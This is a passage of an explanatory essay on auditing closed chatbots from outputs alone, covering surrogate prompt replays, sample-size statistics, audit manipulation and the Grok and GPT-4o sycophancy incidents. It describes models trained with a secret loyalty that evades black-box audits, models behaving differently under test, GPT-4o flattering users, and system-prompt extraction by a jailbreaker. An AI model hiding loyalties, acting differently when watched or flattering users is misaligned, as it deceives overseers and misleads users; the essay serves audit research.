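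A better query can separate some of these pairs. An auditor who suspects a search tool can ask about something that happened this morning, which neither training nor an old prompt could have supplied. Timing may reveal a filter, since OpenAI's can pause an answer for several seconds. If a company added a fact through ordinary training, the model may fail to draw conclusions that it would draw if the fact were in its prompt (Zhang, Choshen and Andreas, 2025, *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*). The paper also presents a way to prepare a model so that training recovers some, and occasionally all, of the prompt's advantage. Asking for such conclusions would be a less useful test against a company that used this method.

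Questions on the right subject can also reveal differences between system prompts. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) describes 100 versions of a Mistral model, half of which had an extra sentence in the system prompt telling them to prefer natural, time-tested approaches. Requests for recommendations could reveal that preference, but not whether it came from the prompt or from training.

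### When the cause matters

A chatbot might respond to a request for a cake recipe with a political speech because of a prompt, the weights or a search tool. The user's experience is the same in each case. The cause also doesn't matter for predicting what the chatbot will do tomorrow, as long as the company changes nothing.

Which configuration produced an output matters for deciding who is responsible and whether they intended the result. Intent affects blame in much of American law, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out.

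The right fix also depends on the cause. A company can delete a line from a prompt in minutes, but that won't help if the same behavior has been trained into the weights. Retraining can overwrite a distilled instruction, though perhaps imperfectly. Snell and colleagues trained a model to associate tasks with numbered labels, then reassigned the tasks and retrained it. The retrained model averaged 70% accuracy on the new assignments, compared with 81% for a model that was given the instructions.

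### Behavior that the auditor never triggers

Two configurations can also look identical because the auditor never tests the condition under which they differ. For example, the chatbot's real prompt might have a line about one election that the candidate prompt lacks. If none of the auditor's questions involve that election, a perfect surrogate may match the target equally well under both prompts.

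If a behavior occurs in a fraction *p* of replies, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent replies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is approximately −log 0.05. After 300 replies with no occurrence, the upper bound is about 1%, which still allows up to about 10,000 occurrences a day for a service that answers a million messages daily.

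Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the calculation in the other direction. To see a behavior at least once with probability 1 − η, an auditor needs about

*n* ≥ log(1/η)/*p*

random queries. If one query in 10,000 triggers the behavior, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 queries. Those queries would produce only three occurrences on average, which is too few for a replay to compare rates. To estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, the auditor would need about 100 occurrences, or a million queries.

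These figures also assume that the auditor's questions resemble the users'. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested with little snow but whose owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. Suppose a trigger that always causes harm appears in one in 10,000 test queries but one in five real ones. Under Srivastava's bound, no method of estimating the rate of harm from 1,000 test queries can guarantee an average error below about 4.5 percentage points.

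### The secret-loyalty experiment

An auditor who can guess the trigger should need far fewer queries. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much it helps to know part of the answer. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden tendency to advance one person's interests. When acting on a user's extreme views would benefit a particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. In other conversations they behaved like ordinary assistants.

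The training data consisted of about 60,000 invented conversations. Some met the condition. Others were similar but lacked the extreme views or involved a different politician, and in those the assistant refused. The training worked at every model size. In 200 new conversations that met the condition, the models encouraged the user about 70% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% in similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% in those about another politician.

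In ordinary conversation, the trained models were very close to the original Qwen models, with an average divergence below 0.005 per token. The original would therefore look like an excellent surrogate, even though it lacks their secret loyalty. Small differences add up over many tokens, so a sensitive test might detect a change, but it wouldn't identify the politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques that used prewritten prompts. They asked about loyalties directly, wrote the opening of the model's answer or of its private notes, had it continue text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They varied what the auditor knew:

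| What the auditor knew | Detection rate for each technique and model size |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17% |

At a 70% activation rate, three suitable conversations would have a 97% chance of revealing the behavior. But most of the techniques were designed to get the model to disclose its loyalty, and few prompts would have recreated the situation it was trained on. The behavior was also fragile. Petri, a program that audits models by conversing with them, triggered the loyalty in only 40–50% of its attempts even when it was given both the politician and the condition.

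Each detection rate comes from only 30 replies, so even with no detections, the upper bound on the true rate is about 9.5%. The zeros are stronger evidence when combined, because the first three rows cover 1,350 replies from the three models, although many of these replies share a prompt. In the last row, the average detection rate was under 5%.

Checking a specific suspicion was more promising. With both the politician and the condition known, the prewritten prompts drew loyal behavior from the 7-billion-parameter model in 18% of replies, compared with 4–8% when the researchers substituted other politicians. This comparison is needed because, with the same information, Petri also got loyal-looking answers from the smallest untrained Qwen in 70% of conversations. Without a good guess, testing 50 politicians under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would require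 20,000 conversations.

### Operators who recognize the auditor

The calculations above assume that the target treats an auditor like any other user. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a 2025 Reuters investigation in which the target did not. Meta tracked the terms that Japanese regulators used to search its public advertising library for scams. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements that appeared. The regulators' searches then showed fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

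A company can also answer every audit query honestly and change its model afterward. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how much the company can change the model if it has to keep the answers it gave. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants from one group, and an auditor checks 100 of them and finds that the model approves 50. The lender could later switch to a model that makes the same decisions on those 100 but approves all of the other 100, or none of them. The group's approval rate could then be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

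Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if the recorded answers determine the result to within a small error, whichever model the company switches to. This can take relatively few queries with simple models, because some answers constrain others, but it is much harder with flexible models. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a company's model can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the queries beats picking them at random. The proof concerns yes-or-no decisions, but chatbots seem at least as flexible, since one sentence in a prompt can change the answers on one subject without changing most others.

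Falsifying answers during an audit can take very little effort. Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, half about each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point over the limit. The company can pass by changing two answers, because 0.01 × 200 = 2. If the auditor already knows the true answers to *k* of the *n* queries and the company changes *m* answers without knowing which ones those are, the chance of catching it is

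1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ

If the auditor knows 20 of the answers and the company changes two, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of catching it. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of queries, then using cryptography to let the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. The company would have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. If it changed a tenth of them, the auditor would catch it 88% of the time with the same 20 known answers.

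Without an independent source of answers, the auditor cannot make this check. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) argues that a company with a single audit interface can adjust its answers there to meet the auditor's threshold without being detected, so the result applies to the interface, not the service that people use. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests comparing the answers with what the auditor could reasonably expect. A surrogate can supply these expectations, but a surprising answer may then mean that the company is cheating or that the surrogate is a poor match for the company's model.

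Explanations from the operator are even easier to fake. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their race and blames their shoes. The service makes its decision with a discriminatory model, builds a harmless model that gives the same answer for that one person, and uses the harmless model to explain the decision. No single explanation can expose this deception. Comparing the explanations given to many people can reveal contradictions, but Le Merrer and Trédan show that an auditor is unlikely to find them with a practical number of queries.

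A model may treat tests differently from ordinary use only because it responds to features that happen to be more common in tests. Santos-Grueiro points out that an evaluator who sees only the test can't distinguish this from a deliberate strategy. To demonstrate, he trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signaled a test and less reliably when the same signal was implicit.

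### Whether outputs are enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conclude that rigorous audits need access to the weights and to records of how the company built and deployed the system. They argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about untested inputs without further assumptions, and that an outsider can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. Outputs can show that a problem exists but give little help in finding its cause or fixing it.

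One of their examples is a chatbot that might tell liberals and conservatives what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can collect conversations in which the chatbot doesn't do this. An auditor with the weights could check whether the model's internal state differs at all between the two kinds of user. Finding no difference would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot treats them alike.

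Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum for every auditor, and compare it to crash-testing a car. The same training data and code can produce many different models, so a flaw in them may never reach users, whereas outputs come from the system people use. An auditor can also reuse the same test when the company changes its model. Some rules concern only outputs. For example, New York City's law on hiring software requires a yearly audit that compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, which an auditor can calculate without knowing why they differ.

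The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that outputs can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and they recommend supplementing outputs with other evidence, including related open models. Their weakest claim is that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, which is true only if the operator can't distinguish auditors from users or chooses not to.

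Casper and colleagues also describe a use of open models that avoids much of the difficulty. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by studying an open model's weights to find a harmful input, then trying that input on the closed model. They used the open model only to choose what to try, and judged whether the attack worked by the closed model's reply. An auditor of the political chatbot could likewise use a surrogate to find questions that seem likely to bring up the subject, then count how often the target raises it. That count is evidence about the target even if the surrogate's weights and prompt differ from the target's.

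How much an auditor loses by not knowing what caused an output depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis works like a legal presumption, and whoever challenges it must supply the evidence. If an accuser has to prove that the company ordered the behavior, the company benefits when the accuser can't tell which configuration produced the outputs. If the rule concerns only the outputs, transcripts can prove a violation, and the company, which can read its own prompt, has to explain it.

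## What the Grok and ChatGPT cases show

Auditors of closed systems rarely find out whether they guessed right. In a few public incidents, however, the company later gave a cause, so its account can be compared with what outsiders had inferred. Outsiders could not check most of what the companies said, but the accounts come from people who could read the whole prompt, change one part of it and rerun the real model.

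### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

The political chatbot in the earlier examples has a real counterpart in Grok. In May 2025, a baseball podcast's account asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok gave them, then went on at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours, it brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" there in many unrelated conversations.

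Outsiders quickly suspected the system prompt. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone would edit the prompt to change a chatbot's output very fast, with no regard for side effects, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users had already found an instruction in Grok's prompt in February, when xAI let them view it, to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI cofounder confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had added it without asking.

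In May, outsiders had no such text. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci a purported copy of the new instruction, but Platformer warned against trusting it. xAI then said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of Grok's account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

If xAI's account is right, the experts identified the correct part of the system from the behavior alone. Their inference was reasonable because the replies all concerned one subject, had nothing to do with the questions and began abruptly. But other fast changes could explain the same behavior. Platformer mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot with an artificially induced obsession, which Anthropic created by a more controlled method than editing a prompt.

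xAI never released the altered wording, so an auditor could not have checked a candidate prompt against it. Grok also questioned the death toll of the Holocaust that month, and when The Decoder (2025) reported on it, xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. It also promised to review changes to them and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. So when Grok next caused a scandal, outsiders could examine its published prompts.

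### Three explanations for the posts of July 2025

On the weekend of 5 and 6 July 2025, xAI added several lines to Grok's published prompt, including instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler".

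Many observers connected the two events. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behavior appeared to stem from the weekend's update, and Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* named both lines as likely contributors. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line that same day, which seemed to support that connection.

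Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who had worked at Twitter, disagreed. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he argued that a change in training was the more likely cause, though he said it was hard to be sure. He reasoned that a developer who wanted to prevent hateful output would do it in post-training, or at least run a separate program to catch it, so a single sentence in the prompt shouldn't have been enough to let it through.

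A few days later, xAI (2025) gave a third explanation. According to its statement, a change to the software that feeds the bot went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and it mistakenly added a set of old instructions to what the model received. xAI switched the bot off about 16 hours later. To find out which of the 11 instructions mattered, its staff ran *ablations*, experiments that take out one part of a system at a time to see whether the behavior stops. They blamed three lines:

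- one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- one that told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply
- one that told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging

xAI said these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to reinforce opinions, including hate speech, that users had already expressed in the same thread.

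If xAI's account is correct, the observers who suspected the published line therefore correctly blamed the prompt but picked the wrong sentence. They were close, because that line is about the same thing as the first of xAI's three. But nothing in the published file pointed to the other two, which made Grok's replies depend on the posts around them.

xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", which contradicts Messing's guess. It doesn't answer his argument. An ablation on one model can show that the model misbehaves with certain lines and behaves without them. It can't show that a differently trained model would have misbehaved with the same lines, and Messing's point was that a well-trained one shouldn't. xAI had an interest in the distinction, too, because it sells its models to other businesses.

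There are other reasons for some caution about xAI's account. The statement gives no numbers from the ablations. The historian Angus Johnston called the idea that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reports that he cited a thread with no earlier bigoted post. The instruction to copy a thread's tone can't explain Grok's behavior in a thread like that, although the line about giving offense might.

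The dates are also awkward, because the Daily Dot (2025) reported that users had found strange Grok posts going back to 5 July, two days before the software change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described complaints that tied Grok's politics to the published prompt, not to any hidden text. The two changes overlapped, and the change to the published prompt may well have caused some of what people saw.

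xAI soon restored a version of the published line, and the result is slight evidence against that line as the main cause of the antisemitic posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if empirical evidence supported them. If the line had been enough to produce praise of Hitler, the praise should have returned, but coverage of the restored line describes a shift to the right and no second round of antisemitic posts. However, xAI had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, according to PolitiFact, so the restored line was used with a different model.

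Grok 4 soon produced the same name for another reason. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. This explanation again comes from xAI, in a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). xAI fixed this by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity. An auditor who compared the prompts before and after would have found a relevant change and could easily have concluded that the old prompt, rather than a search result, caused the answer.

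### What a replay of the published prompt would have missed

Suppose an auditor had run the published prompt on an open model on 8 July, with and without the "politically incorrect" line. If the line had made the model's output offensive, the auditor would have blamed it. If it had made no difference, the auditor would probably have ruled out the prompt and turned to Messing's theory about training. By xAI's account, both conclusions would have been wrong. More queries wouldn't have helped, because the auditor wasn't considering the instructions that xAI blamed.

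The published file was also incomplete in a way that an auditor could not have seen. It may have been an accurate copy of the prompt xAI's staff had written, but for those 16 hours the software that assembled the model's input added other text.

Even with the right instructions, the auditor would have needed to test them in the right kind of conversation. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post has little effect when the post is a polite question about tax policy. On X, users call Grok into threads that other people have started, so the model's input includes those people's posts. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok within such threads. In one, a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler.

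Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose these are the shares of replies that contain hate speech:

| Instructions | Neutral question | Hateful thread |
|---|---|---|
| Published prompt only | 0.1% | 1% |
| Published prompt and the added lines | 0.1% | 20% |

An auditor who asks only neutral questions would find that the lines have no effect, since the rate is 0.1% with or without them. In hateful threads, they raise the rate by 19 percentage points. This is a statistical *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. To detect it, the auditor has to test all four combinations in the table.

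Testing only the bottom right cell would be just as misleading. A model given a hateful thread may copy its tone without being told to, much as the substitute models in Tian's experiments copied the style of earlier turns. To measure how much the candidate lines add, the auditor also needs to test the same threads without them. xAI reported testing its fix by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. Outsiders could have collected some of those threads, although X had deleted many of Grok's replies.

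### The New York Times replay

Outsiders have published one replay of Grok's prompts. Reporters at The New York Times recreated older versions of Grok by running xAI's prompts from different times through Grok's own API, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. They asked 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. No outsider appears to have published a replay that used another company's model or included the threads from July.

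Using the target's own API avoids much of the trouble with surrogates, because the weights may be the same or nearly the same. One question put to Grok was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics when given the prompt from 16 May, but with the prompt from 6 July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

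According to a passage of the Times article quoted by FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates between May and 11 July moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion. If the reporters used the same model throughout, training can't explain these differences. Musk had been complaining that Grok was too "woke", so the leftward movement is a reason for caution about inferring intentions from outputs.

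The answers also moved sharply left in the first update after the antisemitic posts and back again within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. These shifts roughly match the removal and return of the "politically incorrect" line, but they don't isolate its effect, because xAI changed other lines too. For example, the 11 July prompt told Grok not to blindly trust mainstream media.

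xAI offers businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, which gave the reporters a useful control. The Decoder reports that this version's answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Together with the dated prompts, this comparison is good evidence that xAI's published instructions affected Grok's answers to political questions.

The Times's replay of the published prompts is not evidence about what caused the posts of 8 July. It used survey questions, which contain no hateful threads. It also left out whatever the faulty software added, so even a perfect copy of that day's published configuration would not have recreated the system people were using.

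### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later said the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company edited the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Outsiders saw the edit to ChatGPT's prompt first. Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had copies from before and after, and a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator had extracted both. The earlier prompt told ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe", while the later one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The comparison seemed to explain the flattery, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had revealed changes that could have caused it. An OpenAI employee, Aidan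 McLaughlin, had also written that the company "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects".

OpenAI gave a different cause. Its first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how this happened in training. During reinforcement learning, several signals rate each reply that the model writes. One way to picture the combined rating of a reply is as a weighted sum:

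*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Each *r* is the rating from one signal, and each *w* is the weight the developers give that signal. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

A small shift in weighting can reverse which reply wins. Suppose the main signal rates an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users rates them 5 and 9. If the users' signal has 30% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8. (OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and its account is hedged. It calls the explanation an early assessment.)

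Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, likewise stressed that the update was a new set of weights and not just a new prompt. Willison added a correction to the original post, saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line about the user's vibe was not the cause and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. OpenAI changed the prompt as a stopgap while it restored the old model.

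A replay would have looked for the cause of the flattery in the wrong place, but it would probably have seemed to succeed. An auditor could have run the two leaked prompts on an open model. The second prompt explicitly forbids flattery, so almost any model that follows instructions would flatter less with it than with the first. That result would have looked like proof that the first prompt caused the flattery, when it could only show that a prompt can suppress flattery, whatever the cause.

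The useful comparison was between the prompts before and after 25 April, when the flattery began, rather than before and after the repair. If the line about the user's vibe was already there in March, it can't by itself explain why ChatGPT changed in April. An auditor could have checked this with dated copies of the prompt, without running any model. The line may still have contributed, since a model newly trained to please might take "match the user's vibe" further than its predecessor did, but testing that would require the weights of both models.

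The ChatGPT case also weakens an argument that worked for Grok in May. The experts suspected a prompt partly because the behavior appeared suddenly, and training a model takes a long time. But switching to a model that is already trained does not. OpenAI released its new weights over two days and took about 24 hours to restore the old ones, so to an outsider a change of model can look just like an edited prompt.

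OpenAI also found that a user's stored memory sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that this was widespread. An auditor with a new account would have missed any such effect. OpenAI itself missed the problem before release, despite full access to the system. Its automated tests looked good, the users in its trial liked the model, and none of the tests tracked flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

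### The same name in the app and the API

An auditor who studied the flattery by running GPT-4o in OpenAI's API with ChatGPT's leaked prompt would have risked testing the wrong model. ChatGPT used its own custom version of GPT-4o, which Willison (2025) notes had been through five major updates. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance and gave little detail in its release notes about what had changed.

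Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, measured how much answers from an app and an API can differ. They asked chatbots to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution and ended with an unsupported claim that migration and mixing threaten the integrity of populations. They ran the test four times between October 2025 and February 2026. They also included a basic statement about natural selection, which every model rated 95 or above on average, and a discredited claim about inheritance, which every model rated 5 or below.

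The table shows the average ratings that Grok gave to the main statement:

| Date | Model name | Web | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October–3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2 | 24.8 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

In the first round, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92. In the second, they were all close to 71, while the average rating through the API did not change. xAI announced no change, but on 7 November Musk had reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, so a new prompt is one possible cause.

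Another possibility is that the website had started routing requests to a Fast model while still using the name Grok 4. When Scarso and colleagues tested Grok 4 Fast through the API later that month, it rated the statement 70 in all 20 runs, almost the same as the new web average. The Fast models also power the default version of Grok on X. The researchers list routing among the hidden factors that could affect such results, but they don't know what changed. An auditor who assumed the prompt had changed could have spent a long time looking for words that raise Grok 4's rating by 46 points.

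In February, the gap reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast still gave a rating of about 75 through the API, but on the web it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs, and 40 and 42 in the other two. In one run, it answered 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction rather than a judgment about the claim, partly because Grok's reasoning versions gave no zeros on the web. An auditor who used the API as a stand-in for the website would have underestimated the website's ratings in early November and greatly overestimated them in February.

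These results come from a single claim, and the web samples are small because the researchers entered the prompts by hand. With 13 zeros in 15 runs, the true share of zeros could be from about 60% to 98%. Even 60% would be far from the API results, where no run gave a rating below 70. A bigger worry is that a temporary fault could have affected most of the web runs, since they all took place over two days. The API runs used a temperature of 0, while the website's setting was unknown. A difference in temperature could explain why ratings vary more on the web, but probably not an average difference of almost 70 points.

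Other systems were more consistent. In February, the web and API averages differed by 0.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by 20.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. In November, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 web runs but rated it 25 in every API run. Scarso and colleagues conclude that a model's stance on such claims depends on how the company deploys it. Their data support this for Grok and a few others, but an API can clearly be a good stand-in for some apps. Using a reseller can also add error, and the researchers stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed from those of the developers' own APIs by up to 10 points.

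### Drift under a fixed version name

Developers who use an API can often request a dated version of a model, which is supposed to stay the same. Himmelreich (2026) did this in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, which repeats a 2025 study of how OpenAI's models respond to moral dilemmas. One question was whether to pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. Himmelreich sent it to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with no system prompt and the default settings.

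On 5 March 2026, the model answered "Yes" in 30.3% of 1,000 requests. On 14 March, it did so in 14% of 100 requests, although the question, settings and reported version were identical. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The original study had found a "Yes" rate of 41.5% with the same version and question.

Answers were stable within each session, which suggests that something changed between the two dates. Himmelreich thinks the change may have been in a safety filter or another part of the system that runs the model. On 14 March, 69% of replies were refusals or gave no clear answer, which would fit that explanation. Himmelreich had not recorded the *system fingerprint*, a code returned by OpenAI's API that identifies the setup that served each request and can reveal such changes.

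The question's wording made an even larger difference than the date. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, instead of "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "Yes" 99% of the time. An answer that depends so heavily on whether the model declines to engage could also be especially sensitive to filter changes.

An auditor could easily mistake drift of this size for the effect of a prompt. If they had tested one candidate prompt on 5 March and another on 14 March, the results could have differed by 16 percentage points even if both prompts had the same effect.

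## Checks and access that make a surrogate audit credible

Even with careful checks, a replay is not as good as reading the target's prompt. But careful design can show when a match is weak evidence, and most of the precautions require only extra queries.

### A procedure for replaying prompts

1. Run the candidates on the target's own API before trying another company's model. The API may serve slightly different weights from the app, but an unrelated model is likely to respond to prompts much less like the target.
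2. Test each stand-in on instructions whose effect on the target is known. Some apps let users add standing instructions, so the auditor can give the same harmless instruction to the app and the stand-in. The typical gap between their results shows how large a mismatch to expect even from the right prompt. This is only a rough guide, because a user's instructions rank below the hidden prompt.
3. Use stand-ins from several model families. A wrong prompt can win on one model by making up for that model's quirks, which other families may not share.
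4. Include a no-prompt control and *decoys*, which are prompts the auditor has no reason to think the company used. Their writer should know about the behavior but not the auditor's suspicion. Decoys about unrelated topics are too easy to beat.
5. Fix the questions, the measure and the rule for declaring a match in advance, and leave a dated copy with a third party. Switching from percentage points to log-odds can change which prompt wins.
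6. Query all the systems during the same hours. As Himmelreich found, a model's answers can drift within days even under a fixed version name. If the behavior appears late in a conversation, every stand-in also needs the same history, as in Tian's LINEUP test.
7. Report every candidate, including the failures. If each wrong prompt has a 10% chance of matching, the chance that at least one of 20 will match is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

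### An invented audit

Suppose the political chatbot's company also sells its model through an API. The auditor again suspects that the chatbot runs on either prompt A, which permits the subject, or prompt B, which promotes it. A colleague writes 19 decoys, and the auditor picks two open models, X and Y, from different families.

The auditor first gives the app and the stand-ins 12 instructions about harmless subjects such as gardening. The typical gap from the app's log-odds is 0.3 for the API model, 0.9 for X and 1.1 for Y. The auditor decides to count a prompt as a match if it brings a stand-in within two typical gaps of the target.

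Volunteers then ask the app 1,000 everyday questions over two days, while a program sends the same questions to the stand-ins. The subject comes up in 30% of the app's replies.

| Prompt | API model | Open model X | Open model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| A: the subject is legitimate | 12% | 9% | 26% |
| B: look for chances to raise it | 29% | 45% | 64% |
| Best decoy: add views that the media neglect | 31% | 12% | 35% |

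On the API model, prompt A is 1.15 away from the target in log-odds, well outside the limit of 0.6. Prompt B is 0.05 away, but so is the best decoy, which doesn't mention the subject. Without the decoys, prompt B's result would have looked like a success. The other 18 decoys produce rates of 14% or less and fail.

Prompt B therefore ties for first among 20 prompts, counting itself and the decoys. A prompt drawn at random from the 20 would rank as high one time in ten. More importantly, the two prompts support different accusations. One is that the company ordered its chatbot to promote the subject, and the other is that it wrote a general line about neglected views without foreseeing the effect.

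The open models can't break the tie because their limits (1.8 for X and 2.2 for Y) are so wide that A, B and the decoy all pass on both. An auditor who had used only Y and picked the closest prompt would have chosen A, but the API results are evidence against A.

A follow-up could count how often the app raises *other* neglected subjects, since the decoy should encourage those too. The follow-up would need new replies and a new plan, because the auditor thought of this measure after seeing the results.

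### What an audit can claim

Different claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This prompt can cause such behavior in some model | One model, tested with and without the prompt on the same questions |
| This prompt can cause it in the target's model | The same test on the target's API, with evidence that the app runs that model |
| This prompt explains the target's behavior better than the rivals tested | A stand-in tested on known instructions, serious decoys that fit worse, and the same result on new questions |
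| The target used this prompt | The operator's record of what the model received, or a technical proof |
| This prompt caused the target's behavior | Evidence that the target used it, and a test of the real system with and without it |

The invented audit supports the second claim for prompt B, if the app runs the API's model. It can't support the third because of the decoy. Proof that a company used a prompt doesn't show that the prompt caused the behavior, either. ChatGPT's prompt contained the line about matching the user's vibe, but OpenAI traced the flattery to training.

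### Published prompts

The simplest alternative to guessing a prompt is for the company to publish it, with a dated record of every change. Neumann and colleagues used such records to trace how Anthropic's instructions to Claude on creative writing changed within months from permitting some sexual or violent content to forbidding graphic content. They also saw that xAI edited Grok's prompt again on 15 July 2025 to add a line telling Grok not to take its views from Musk, xAI or its own earlier statements.

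Outsiders still have to trust that the model receives the published prompt. According to xAI, Grok received different text for 16 hours that month. An auditor can run the published prompt on the API and compare the answers with the app's. A mismatch suggests that the two setups differ, but the cause could be the prompt, the weights or a search tool.

A company could make the check much stronger by recording a *hash* of each complete input just before it enters the model. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing one letter of the text changes the code. An inspector could later compute the hash of the published prompt combined with the user's messages and see whether it matches the recorded one. This would have exposed Grok's extra instructions, provided that xAI computed the hash after its software had added them.

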